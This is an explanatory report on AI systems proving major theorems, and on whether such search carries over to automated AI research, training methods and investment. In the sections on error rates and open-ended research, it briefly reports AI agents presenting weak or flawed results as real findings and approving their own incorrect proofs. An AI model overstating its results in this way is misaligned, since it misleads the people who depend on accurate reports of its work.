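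Division can save work in other calculations. We can add up 1 + x + x² + … + x^1023 by computing (x^1024 − 1)/(x − 1), which takes ten squarings and one division, along with two subtractions. The obvious method without division is to multiply (1 + x)(1 + x²)(1 + x⁴)…(1 + x^512), which takes nine squarings and nine other multiplications. A lower bound for methods without division therefore may not apply to methods that use it.

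For matrix multiplication, however, this gap is probably small. Strassen proved in 1973 that, over infinite number systems such as the real numbers, division can't reduce the number of multiplications and divisions needed for this kind of task. Somebody could probably close most of the gap by formalising his argument.

### The circuit bound that OpenAI didn't announce

The same paper contains the lower bound on circuits that Williams and Zamir noticed after publication. According to Fakti.bg, any Boolean circuit (a network of simple logic gates) that decides whether a list of n items contains a repeat needs at least about n(log n)^a gates, where a is some positive constant.

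Earlier lower bounds for comparable problems were linear, meaning that they grew in proportion to n, as 5n does. The new bound eventually outgrows every multiple of n, though perhaps only for enormous lists. If a were 0.1 and the logarithm were base 2, n(log n)^a would overtake 5n only when log n passed 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million. The length of such a list would have almost three million decimal digits.

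The Lean files don't fully cover this bound. Infobae reports that Zamir is still sure it is correct, because deriving it from the formalised part takes little extra mathematics. A separate preprint stating the bound appeared on 4 December, but it hadn't been peer-reviewed either.

Zamir called OpenAI's paper long, confusing and badly written, and said he didn't know whether anyone at the company had reviewed it before publication. A formal check covers only the theorems that somebody has chosen to formalise, so it took human readers to notice that the paper contained a possibly more important theorem about circuits, which the model had not been asked about.

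### Proofs in prose only

Of the 372 families of results that OpenAI released on 6 October, 245 had no Lean proof at the time. Readers have to check these by reading the proofs themselves. According to Mediafax, the company describes the manuscripts as raw research output and warns that some results may contain problems.

OpenAI soon withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts, less than half a per cent. Withdrawals reflect only the problems that somebody has noticed, and specialists can take months to read one difficult paper, so a low count after a few weeks doesn't mean that the rest are right.

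Measured error rates from earlier in 2026 are much higher. About two-thirds of Aletheia's graded answers on Erdős problems were fundamentally flawed, although its own checker had passed them, and only two of the public models' ten confident proofs in the first round of First Proof were right. OpenAI's October model was much stronger, so its manuscripts probably have a lower error rate. But these results show that a model's approval of its own proof can be very weak evidence that the proof is right.

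It is harder to measure how often human referees miss errors, because new research has no answer key. The referees in First Proof had the advantage of knowing that each lemma had a proof. The 42 per cent of FrontierMath problems that Epoch AI had to correct or remove give some idea of how many mistakes experts can overlook. (Writing a problem with a single answer is a different task from refereeing a proof, so the two error rates may differ.)

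### Correct but hard to understand

A proof can be correct without teaching mathematicians much. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes manuscript is 166 pages long, and several mathematicians told NPR it was virtually unreadable. Gómez-Serrano complained that it doesn't distinguish important parts from routine ones. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it.

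How much it matters that people understand a proof depends on why they wanted it. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a correct proof would make all of them unconditional, even if nobody understood why the hypothesis is true. For Navier–Stokes, mathematicians mainly hoped to learn new methods from a solution. Buckmaster told NPR that deeper insight into the equations would probably give them a new toolkit, which could lead to better models of turbulence and lift.

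Mathematicians also hoped the Riemann hypothesis would lead to new methods. In a March interview that Understanding AI quotes, Terence Tao said people prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If so, the Lean code settles the question, but mathematicians have yet to gain much of what made the problem valuable.

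Maynard was "98 or 99 percent certain" that the proof was right before the communities had certified it, according to a press report reprinted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. He later called himself "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, IBTimes Australia reports.

Brian Conrad of Stanford was much more critical, calling it "completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he didn't fully understand. Conrad had supervised the doctoral thesis of Alessandro Masullo, who released his own unfinished proof of the hypothesis on the same day after working on it for almost twelve years without AI. Conrad thought Masullo's proof was credible and had no major gaps, but Masullo said the draft, which is over 900 pages long, was not fit for submission. Mathematicians can study the ideas in Masullo's draft but don't yet know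 whether it is right, whereas they know that Alpöge's proof is right but find its ideas hard to study.

Releasing the code early let others check it within days and start to simplify it, as Alpöge had expected. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, which they had made with Claude's help.

| Version | Lines of Lean | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
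| Original, 20 November | 17.4 million | – |
| Readable version, 25 November | About 300,000 | About 1/58 |
| Compact version, 25 November | About 76,000, without comments and blank lines | About 1/230 |

Both versions prove the same results as the original, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the compact version a day later and found no errors. This sort of editing is much safer in Lean than in prose, because a computer can recheck the whole argument after every change.

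Much of the original length was therefore unnecessary, and removing it took only days. But 76,000 lines would still fill about 1,900 pages at 40 lines per page. The version meant for readers is also about four times as long as the compact one, which suggests that shortening a proof and making it clearer are partly separate tasks.

Rubinstein is also writing an explanation in ordinary mathematical prose, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The 22 November version was 265 pages long, and several intermediate results still lacked proofs that people could easily follow.

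Mathematicians have quickly understood and built on some shorter AI proofs. They built on both the unit-distance result and the 13-page proof that ω is at most 9/4 within a month of its release. It is too early to say whether they will do the same, more slowly, with the Riemann and Navier–Stokes proofs, or whether the length and style of those proofs will keep most people from trying.

### The Clay Institute's conditions

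The Clay Mathematics Institute requires more than a successful computer check before it considers awarding its million-dollar prize. According to unwire.hk, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, then at least two years must pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it.

The Riemann and Navier–Stokes solutions both dated from autumn 2026, so neither could have met the waiting period by December of that year. If a qualifying outlet had published either one that month, the institute could have considered it in December 2028 at the earliest. Alpöge's proof also needed a paper, or a decision that Lean code could count as one. On 22 November, the institute's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved.

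The institute's president, Martin Bridson, called the Riemann result "an announcement of historic significance", but said that the prize rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that any award would have to wait until formal verification was finished. "We haven't decided," he said of the prize in comments to the BBC in December, relayed in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

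## How far does mathematical search resemble long-horizon algorithm discovery?

Anyone can rerun the Riemann proof through a checker and get the same answer, but AI research rarely has a check like that. Someone with a new idea for training language models has to train a model with it, compare that model with others and decide whether the difference is real. Success in mathematics is therefore only partial evidence that AI systems can find better ways to build AI systems, and the strength of that evidence depends on the part of AI research.

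### What the two searches share

A prover and a system that designs algorithms both search for a rare good candidate among far too many to try. The candidates may be proofs, graphs, programs or training recipes, and an evaluator accepts, rejects or scores each one.

Mathematical search and algorithm discovery also both need useful intermediate steps. A prover collects lemmas, and a system that speeds up training code collects small savings. Ten changes that each make the code 2 per cent faster make it about 22 per cent faster together, as long as they don't interfere with each other. But a lemma stays proved whatever the prover does next, while a change that speeds up training may stop helping after the next change, or on a larger model.

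Persistence also helps in both searches. OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to find their Navier–Stokes proof, and AI research projects can take months. How much an agent can learn in that time depends on how long it waits for feedback on each attempt. In 88 hours, it can get feedback on 5,280 successive attempts if each wait is a minute, but only 11 if each wait is eight hours. Running more copies produces more feedback, but no more successive rounds of learning from it.

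The table compares two kinds of mathematical search with two kinds of AI research. The times and costs are rough. A chip routine is a program that carries out one operation on an AI chip. (Engineers call it a kernel, but it has nothing to do with Lean's.)

| | Proof search | Construction search | Chip routine | New training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Lean proofs of a fixed statement | Objects, or programs that build them | Programs for one operation, such as matrix multiplication | Changes to a model's design, data or training procedure |
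| Judge | Lean's kernel | A scoring program | Correctness tests and a timer | Benchmarks on a trained model, then researchers |
| Cost of a judgement | Usually seconds of computing | Seconds to hours of computing | Seconds to minutes on a chip | Minutes for a tiny model, up to millions of dollars at full scale |
| Noise | None | None if the scorer is exact | Small variations in timing | Large, and a small-scale gain may vanish at full scale |
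| Length of task | Minutes to days | Hours to days | Hours to days | Weeks to months |

Chip routines are the closest match to mathematics, but even they can pass every test and still be wrong, because tests cover only the inputs someone chose to try.

### What one success costs

Suppose each candidate succeeds with probability p, and that generating it costs g and checking it costs v. On average it takes 1/p candidates to get one success, and each of them costs g + v, so the expected cost per success is

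(g + v)/p.

Suppose each candidate costs $0.10 to write (g) and has a 0.001 probability of working (p). If each check costs a tenth of a cent, as it might for a short Lean proof, a success costs about $101 on average. If the check is a $1,000 training run and p and g stay the same, a success costs about $1 million.

Good judgement about which candidates to try is worth much more when checking them is expensive. Suppose a researcher can make each candidate ten times as likely to succeed by spending $100 on thinking about it first. A discovery about AI training then costs about $110,000 instead of $1 million, but a proof costs about $10,000 instead of $101, because the thinking costs more than the failed checks it prevents. Blind guessing can therefore make sense in Lean but be far too expensive in AI research, where people value this kind of judgement and call it research taste.

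A cheap proxy can also help. Researchers often try an idea on a small model before they pay to try it on a large one. Suppose this small test costs $1 and passes 80 per cent of good ideas and 2 per cent of bad ones. If 100 out of 100,000 ideas are good, the test passes 80 of them along with 1,998 bad ones. The ideas cost $10,000, the small tests cost $100,000 and the 2,078 full runs cost about $2.08 million, or about $27,000 in total for each of the 80 successes. If the test passes 20 per cent of the bad ideas, the cost per success rises to about $250,000.

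| How the search chooses candidates | Check costs $0.001 | Check costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Blind guesses | $101 | $1,000,000 |
| Careful proposals at $100 each | $10,000 | $110,000 |
| Blind guesses and a good $1 test | – | $27,000 |
| Blind guesses and a poor $1 test | – | $250,000 |

A good proxy removes most of the disadvantage in this example, though a training discovery still costs about 270 times as much as a proof. The proxy may also become less reliable as the search gets stronger. A system that tries thousands of ideas on a small model will tend to find ideas that work only on small models, just as evolutionary searches found functions that were positive only at the points the scorer tested.

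Like the pass@k formula, this one assumes that attempts are independent and p is fixed, but a good lemma can raise p suddenly. Finding a proof can be expensive even when checking it is cheap. The Navier–Stokes proof cost OpenAI millions of dollars, mainly because its agents had to generate so much text to find it.

### When the judge is noisy

Noise increases the compute needed for checks even further. Suppose training time varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 1 per cent, and a change makes training 0.5 per cent faster. Researchers need 72 runs with the change and 72 without it for the gain to be three times the standard error of the comparison.

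When a system keeps the best of many noisy measurements, it also tends to select lucky ones. If an agent times 100 changes that don't affect speed, once each, the best of them will look about 2.5 per cent faster. Lean returns the same result every time it checks a given proof, so a prover can make a million attempts without this problem.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. In July, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, reported on six agent runs that started from a speedrun record of about 86 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but when METR timed their final code again, it was no faster than the code they had started with.

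GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. To value them, METR estimated each agent's expenditure horizon, the budget above which people give better value than the agent. Answers from two experienced contributors implied that a 1 per cent gain takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. The agents' horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000. With $3,000, the best agent and a person would each gain about 1.2 per cent.

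METR suggests a reason why agents fall behind, which is that they can find only some types of improvement. Once an agent has used those up, running it again adds little. (METR did not test people working with agents, who might do better than either alone.)

### AI research with a clear score

Anthropic has reported far larger gains from similar work. Its *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company runs on each new model. The model must speed up code that trains a small AI model, and the code must still pass the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

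The starting code probably explains most of the difference between the 52-fold and 1.2 per cent gains. Anthropic warns that its speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves and isn't a gain in real training. NanoGPT left much less room because people had been improving it for a long time. By some measures, training a model to the standard of GPT-2, the 2019 model on which the contest is based, had already become 700 times as efficient. Anthropic's test is better evidence that models have improved quickly at this kind of work than that they can speed up code that experts have already optimised.

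Agents have also done well on a harder problem with a fixed score. Anthropic asked them to find a way for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute.

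The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and how to score it. The method they found also didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. It passed a small-scale proxy test but not a fuller one, and a proof has no equivalent of that fuller test.

METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, 14 August 2026) used public records to compare the pace of discovery in several fields. People and AI systems were finding software vulnerabilities much faster than before and mathematical results somewhat faster, but the pace of optimisations had not increased dramatically. This counts against a simple analogy between mathematical search and algorithm discovery, since many optimisations are easy to check. However, AI companies may keep their best optimisations secret, and the note came out before the autumn's mathematical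 results.

### Does training on mathematics improve other skills?

Mathematics could also contribute less directly, if training on it makes a model better at other work. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models that did well on mathematics benchmarks. The other tests included science questions, coding, planning, and tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation. Only some of the models had also improved at these.

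The training method seems to affect whether learning mathematics improves a model's other skills. When Huan and colleagues trained one base model on mathematics alone, reinforcement learning improved its other skills, while training it to copy worked solutions often damaged them. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts and so changes the model less. These mid-2025 models were much weaker than those that now prove new theorems, so the result may not hold for today's systems.

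Trends across benchmarks are consistent with transfer from mathematics to other tasks but don't prove it. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on an index of mathematics benchmarks, on its general Epoch Capabilities Index, and on METR's measure of the length of tasks agents can complete. Reasoning models seemed to drive all three speedups. But developers also train these models on code and other subjects, so training on mathematics may have contributed little to the speedups outside mathematics.

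*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that transfer is limited because nobody gets good at most things without practice, and AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise them. Automated researchers couldn't easily supply that data, because they can't judge success at a task they don't yet understand. Mathematics avoids this problem to an unusual degree, since a kernel can check a proof even in a field that is new to the model.

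### Research without a clear score

On 6 September OpenAI claimed to have built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August the company's agents were doing 3.1 working days of activity for every day worked by its research staff.

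The same announcement contains evidence that the intern needs a lot of supervision. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, interprets the company's chart of these results as showing that agents can work reliably only on short tasks. The measurements are imperfect because an automated classifier judged most of the work and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. High-level planning remained a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

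In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could work without that supervision. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, a separate budget for chips and full access to the web. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

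The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible directions much like the authors' own, then ruled them out using small datasets, some of them synthetic. They presented these weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, and neither spent half of the money for model calls.

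An expensive or noisy check can't fully explain these failures. The agents regularly sent their drafts to AI reviewers. Over dozens of rounds, the reviewers never recommended acceptance and found many of the faults the authors later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Lean's error messages give a prover specific errors to repair, whereas an agent told that its experiment is too small to support its conclusion still has to think of a better one.

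Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent harness and saw nearly all the same failures, so one badly designed harness probably didn't cause them. They haven't tested GPT-6 Astra or the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof, which may do better.

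Blind peer review would avoid the bias but would add noise. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A repeat of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many machine-written papers and mention only the ones that are accepted.

Anthropic tried to measure research judgement separately by collecting 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asking models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. For Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, the figure was 51 per cent. On 127 other moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent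 of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent shows that judgement is improving, but it was measured on moments chosen because the researcher had done badly.

### Where the resemblance ends

The important distinction in both fields is whether the work has a fixed goal and a fast, exact test. Some AI research has both, and it closely resembles proof search. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect AI to help most with work that is easy to verify, such as making models run faster, and less with designing new architectures. Evolutionary search, a method also used in mathematics, has already improved chip routines and scheduling at Google through AlphaEvolve.

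Some mathematics looks more like open-ended AI research. If a specialist needs an eight-hour day to check a prose proof, at the $150 an hour that METR assumed for NanoGPT contributors, each check costs $1,200. With the same p and g as before, a success would cost about $1.2 million, slightly more than a discovery tested by training runs. Lean saves that money only after somebody has stated the problem formally, and neither Lean nor a benchmark can determine which problems deserve attention.

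Mathematical search least resembles the search for a new training method that has to work at full scale. The method's value depends on many other choices in the same model, and METR notes that researchers may not be able to measure it accurately until they have spent millions of dollars on training. An agent that can try 10,000 proofs in an afternoon cannot try full-scale training runs nearly as often. Still, ideas from small models sometimes carry over to large ones. For example, contributors to NanoGPT invented Muon, an optimiser that developers have since widely adopted.

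### How much a faster part speeds up the whole

Even where AI systems work very well, the effect on a whole project may be modest. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and a fraction f of it becomes s times as fast. The rest still takes 1 − f, and the faster part takes f/s, so the overall speed-up is

1/((1 − f) + f/s).

By Amdahl's law, if 30% of a job becomes 10 times as fast, the whole job becomes only about 1.37 times as fast. Replacing 10 with the 52 from Anthropic's test raises that to 1.42, and an infinitely fast system would raise it to 1.43.

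The same law explains why AlphaEvolve's 23 per cent gain on one routine shortened Gemini's training by only 1 per cent.

The law applies to cost as well as time. In most of METR's NanoGPT runs, experiments accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the cost. If experiments make up 70 per cent and their cost stays the same, cutting all other costs by a factor of ten lowers the total by a factor of 1.37. METR thinks its agents ran more experiments than they needed, so a better agent could also save money by running fewer.

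Much of the disagreement over AI research concerns the size of f, the share of the work that agents speed up. Anthropic suggests that setting the direction may be a single-digit percentage of the work. If it were 5 per cent and agents did everything else ten times as fast, research would be about 6.9 times as fast overall. No company has published a breakdown that would settle the size of f, and it may shrink in practice as new bottlenecks appear. At Anthropic, for example, people now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

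Amdahl's law also assumes that the job stays the same. When part of the work takes less time, people do more of it. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes to a class of errors in Anthropic's software. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. Nobody would otherwise have done the work, so comparing completion times would miss the benefit.

### Whether the gains could feed on themselves

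Even modest gains in AI's ability to do AI research could be important because, unlike a better prover, which doesn't normally make the next prover easier to build, a better AI researcher might help to build its successor. A report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for Forethought, a research organisation, argues that this feedback could be strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

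Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether that is happening by asking under what conditions progress would keep accelerating without more staff or computing power. They estimate that raising a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by one point requires algorithms about 15 per cent more efficient, and that algorithmic efficiency has grown roughly in proportion to research effort. Each extra point would therefore have to make research at least 15 per cent more productive for the next one to arrive sooner.

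The actual figure is probably lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave little measurable help to engineers when it came out in February 2025. More recently, Anthropic staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a ninefold gain.

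The fourfold estimate is probably too high, which strengthens the conclusion. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the benefit of each extra point seems to be rising. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Their estimate also relies on uncertain inputs, including a growth rate for algorithmic efficiency from 2024.

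Some improvements can't compound for long. If a chip routine already uses half of the chip's theoretical capacity, no search can make it more than twice as fast. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that part of a gain may be lost during training, testing and deployment, and that the rest returns only after a delay. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that the most extreme forecasts, in which capabilities approach infinity in a finite time, require the time needed for each round of improvement to fall rapidly towards zero. A prover can reuse a new lemma within seconds, but an improved training method helps the next researcher only after somebody has trained a model with it.

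Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, concentrated in fields where a computer can check the results, such as software, games and mathematics. Old mathematical problems could then be solved quickly while progress elsewhere remained slow, and a growing list of theorems would be a poor guide to the pace of AI research as a whole.

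## Why do AI developers put compute into mathematics?

Proving a theorem earns very little money. The Navier–Stokes search cost OpenAI millions of dollars, more than the Clay Institute's prize is worth. Developers have other reasons to put compute into mathematics. They have stated some publicly, and outsiders can only infer the rest from what the companies build and fund.

### Rewards without human graders

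Training on verifiable rewards is the dominant way to improve reasoning models after their initial training on text, according to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The standard algorithm is called GRPO. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe a typical version:

1. The model makes several attempts at one problem, say eight.
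2. A program gives each attempt a reward r, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program computes each attempt's advantage, A = (r − m)/s, where m is the average reward of the eight attempts and s is their standard deviation. (It adds a tiny number to s to avoid dividing by zero.)
4. Training makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the text of attempts with a negative advantage less probable.

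If two of the eight attempts are right, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero, so a model learns nothing from problems it never solves.

A developer can run this loop on as many problems as it can collect or generate, and AlphaProof had 80 million. But the loop works only where a checker exists, and *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) gives mathematics and competitive programming as the main examples of such fields. This makes mathematics more attractive because few other subjects have so many checkable problems. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't said what share of their training compute goes to mathematics, so the size of this incentive can only be inferred.

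### Does the training add ability?

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more likely to give answers it could already find. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt or a few, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems before training than after it when given 128 attempts at each.

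An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Chance of solving A in one attempt | Chance of solving B in one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks each question once, but it can no longer solve B at all.

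Yue and colleagues also found that the original model was quite likely to produce the trained model's solutions. By contrast, a model trained to copy a stronger model's written reasoning, a method called distillation, solved more problems than its original at every k they tried. They left open whether much longer reinforcement learning would do the same.

One objection is that pass@k counts lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, and argues that by this measure the training promotes correct reasoning. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the reasoning by hand. The original model reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of the 25 hard problems it had solved, and the trained model's figure was 23 out of 25. Guessing therefore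 doesn't explain their result on those problems, though the sample is small.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a clearer counterexample. On one family of puzzles, a small model solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts at each, but solved all of them after reinforcement learning in stages.

Work from 2026 supports both sides. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces such losses to problems the original model rarely solves. A group of attempts usually misses the rare solution, so training doesn't reinforce it. Keeping the model close to its original behaviour on those problems preserved many of the rare solutions.

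Cai and colleagues raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. But at the start of each of three rounds, they gave the model a stronger teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond the model's limit. Some of the new ability may therefore have come from the teacher, as in distillation.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) reconciles these findings by proposing that the effect of training depends on what the model can already do. If the model sometimes produces a complete solution, training makes that solution more common. If it has every necessary skill but doesn't combine them, training can teach the combination only if a complete solution turns up by chance. If it lacks one of the skills, it first needs other training data. In Qu's tests on three small models, some had mastered every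 separate step of a task but still learned nothing from the rewards, because they never produced a full solution. A modest number of worked examples combining the steps was enough for them to start learning.

This explanation fits the evidence best, though Qu's tasks were artificial. It also makes the dispute less important to developers. Suppose a model would write a correct proof of some theorem once in a trillion attempts, and training raises that to once in a hundred. The proof was arguably always within the model's range, but nobody could have found it by sampling before the training. Even when training only makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, customers who ask once benefit. The loss of rare solutions is a bigger problem for Lean provers, which can make thousands of attempts. Most of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so their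 results may not hold for the much larger training runs behind the autumn's proofs.

### Problems that can still separate models

Developers also need tests that their newest models don't pass easily. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview about the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Noam Brown of OpenAI recalled that in 2024 companies still announced new models with scores on grade-school word problems. He said companies had since used two levels of American competition problems and then the national olympiad, and each test in turn had become too easy for the models.

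OpenAI says that it evaluates models on open research problems during development, and it expanded these tests after its models saturated its mathematics benchmarks. Evaluating models is therefore a well-documented motive for putting compute into mathematics. The tests can also be fairly cheap, judging by the ten August solutions.

Open problems have no published solution for a model to memorise. But they don't replace benchmarks well, because nobody knows in advance how hard each one is. If two models both fail, the problem may be far beyond them, or the statement may be false. If a model succeeds, somebody has to check an unfamiliar proof.

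Long tests also slow development. Alexander Wei, who worked on the olympiad model with Brown, estimated that an olympiad problem takes a strong student an hour and a half and a piece of research takes a mathematician about 1,500 hours. Brown pointed out that if a model has to think for 1,500 hours, anyone testing it has to wait that long. One run would take about two months, and the company may have a better model by the time it finishes. Running many agents in parallel can shorten the wait, as it did for Navier–Stokes.

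A solved open problem is also more newsworthy than another benchmark score. OpenAI's results are good publicity, but without a list of failed attempts, they are a poor public measure of progress. The company presumably has such a list and can use it to compare models internally.

### Practice for an automated researcher

OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and repeated this target when it announced its research intern in September. Its staff present mathematics as practice for building one. *AI Math Reasoning* (2026), an outside summary of an OpenAI podcast, says Sébastien Bubeck and Ernest Ryu described mathematics as a test of whether a model can sustain a long argument, since one bad step can ruin pages of work. The same kind of system could then search the literature, try approaches and check its own results over days.

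Ryu's own example took a good deal of human work. He spent 12 hours over three nights guiding ChatGPT and checking its output on a 42-year-old problem related to Yurii Nesterov's work on optimisation. The Navier–Stokes agents needed less guidance on the mathematics.

The olympiad team said it wanted techniques that OpenAI could use elsewhere, namely longer thinking, parallel agents and training on tasks that are hard to check. Its members had seen the limits of narrower work. Brown and Wei had both worked on an AI system for the board game Diplomacy, and Brown had also built poker systems, and these projects took years and produced programs that could do only one thing. The team avoided Lean for the same reason. Wei thought that people could reason informally about far more of the world than they could formalise.

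Developers value mathematics partly because computers can check it, and partly because it includes prose proofs, which computers can't check. These reasons are compatible because a prose proof is harder to grade than a number but much easier to grade than a research plan. Three former medallists graded each of the model's olympiad proofs and agreed every time. Three AI researchers seem very unlikely to agree so consistently about which experiment to run next.

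The core team was three people and its final push lasted about two months, though it relied on the work of many others at OpenAI. This suggests that the project was a modest addition to general research on reasoning, at least in staff time. These statements are good evidence of what OpenAI hopes for, but not that the plan will work, because it is uncertain whether skill at mathematics carries over to AI research (see the previous section).

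### Algorithms that pay for themselves

A better algorithm can save a developer enough money to cover the cost of finding it. Suppose a training run costs $500 million. A method that cuts the compute by 1 per cent would save $5 million on that run, or $50 million over ten such runs.

If the search costs c and has a probability q of finding such a method, it is worth running for one training run when

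q × $5 million > c.

A $500,000 search therefore needs more than a 10 per cent chance of success to pay for itself, or only 1 per cent if the savings apply to ten runs. A company that is short of chips may not spend less after a success. It can use the freed capacity to train a larger model or serve more customers, which may be worth more than the money it would have saved.

The best evidence of an actual return comes from Google, which reports savings from AlphaEvolve in Gemini's training and in its data centres. Google hasn't published the cost of the searches in comparable terms, so outsiders can't calculate the profit. Lanyon AI (2026), a start-up founded by mathematicians and physicists, hopes to sell something similar. Its listed targets include chip routines and the running of AI models. Its claims about its system's speed and cost come from its own press release.

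This incentive applies to construction search much more than to theorem proving. Even OpenAI's bound of 9/4 on the matrix multiplication exponent saves no computing time in practice.

### What investors have paid for

Success at mathematics impresses investors. Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia said in the olympiad interview that a gold medal was already on Sam Altman's slides when he pitched OpenAI to the firm in 2021. She called the medal one of the most important milestones on the way to superintelligence.

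Investors have also funded companies devoted to formal mathematics. Harmonic, which makes the Aristotle prover, reports in *Announcing Our Series C Funding As We Build Momentum Towards Mathematical Superintelligence* that its latest round raised $120 million at a valuation of $1.45 billion. Nvidia's venture arm took part, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia’s NVentures backs Harmonic AI in funding round for mathematical superintelligence* (2026).

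Axiom Math was valued at $300 million in October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Axiom gets $64M to develop new knowledge with advanced mathematics* (2025). Five months later it raised another $200 million, and Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* puts its value at $1.6 billion. Sacra, which researches private companies, gives slightly different figures for that round in its profile *axiom math* and says that Axiom had no revenue. Harmonic announced new products in October without giving a revenue figure.

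Several younger companies mainly want to prove things about software or written rules:

- **Math Inc.** works on autoformalization. VCBacked's *Math* gives its total funding as $15 million. That may be incomplete, because the page doesn't name Hack VC, which says it has invested.
- **&Truth**, whose founders include computer scientists from Stanford and the National University of Singapore, plans AI-built proofs about code, according to TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs*.
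- **Pramaana Labs** translates tax, medical and financial rules into formal language, as Business Standard's *Pramaana Labs raises $27 million in seed funding led by Khosla Ventures* describes.
- **Sequent** searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules. One of its backers is Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment in Anthropic, as Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*, reports.

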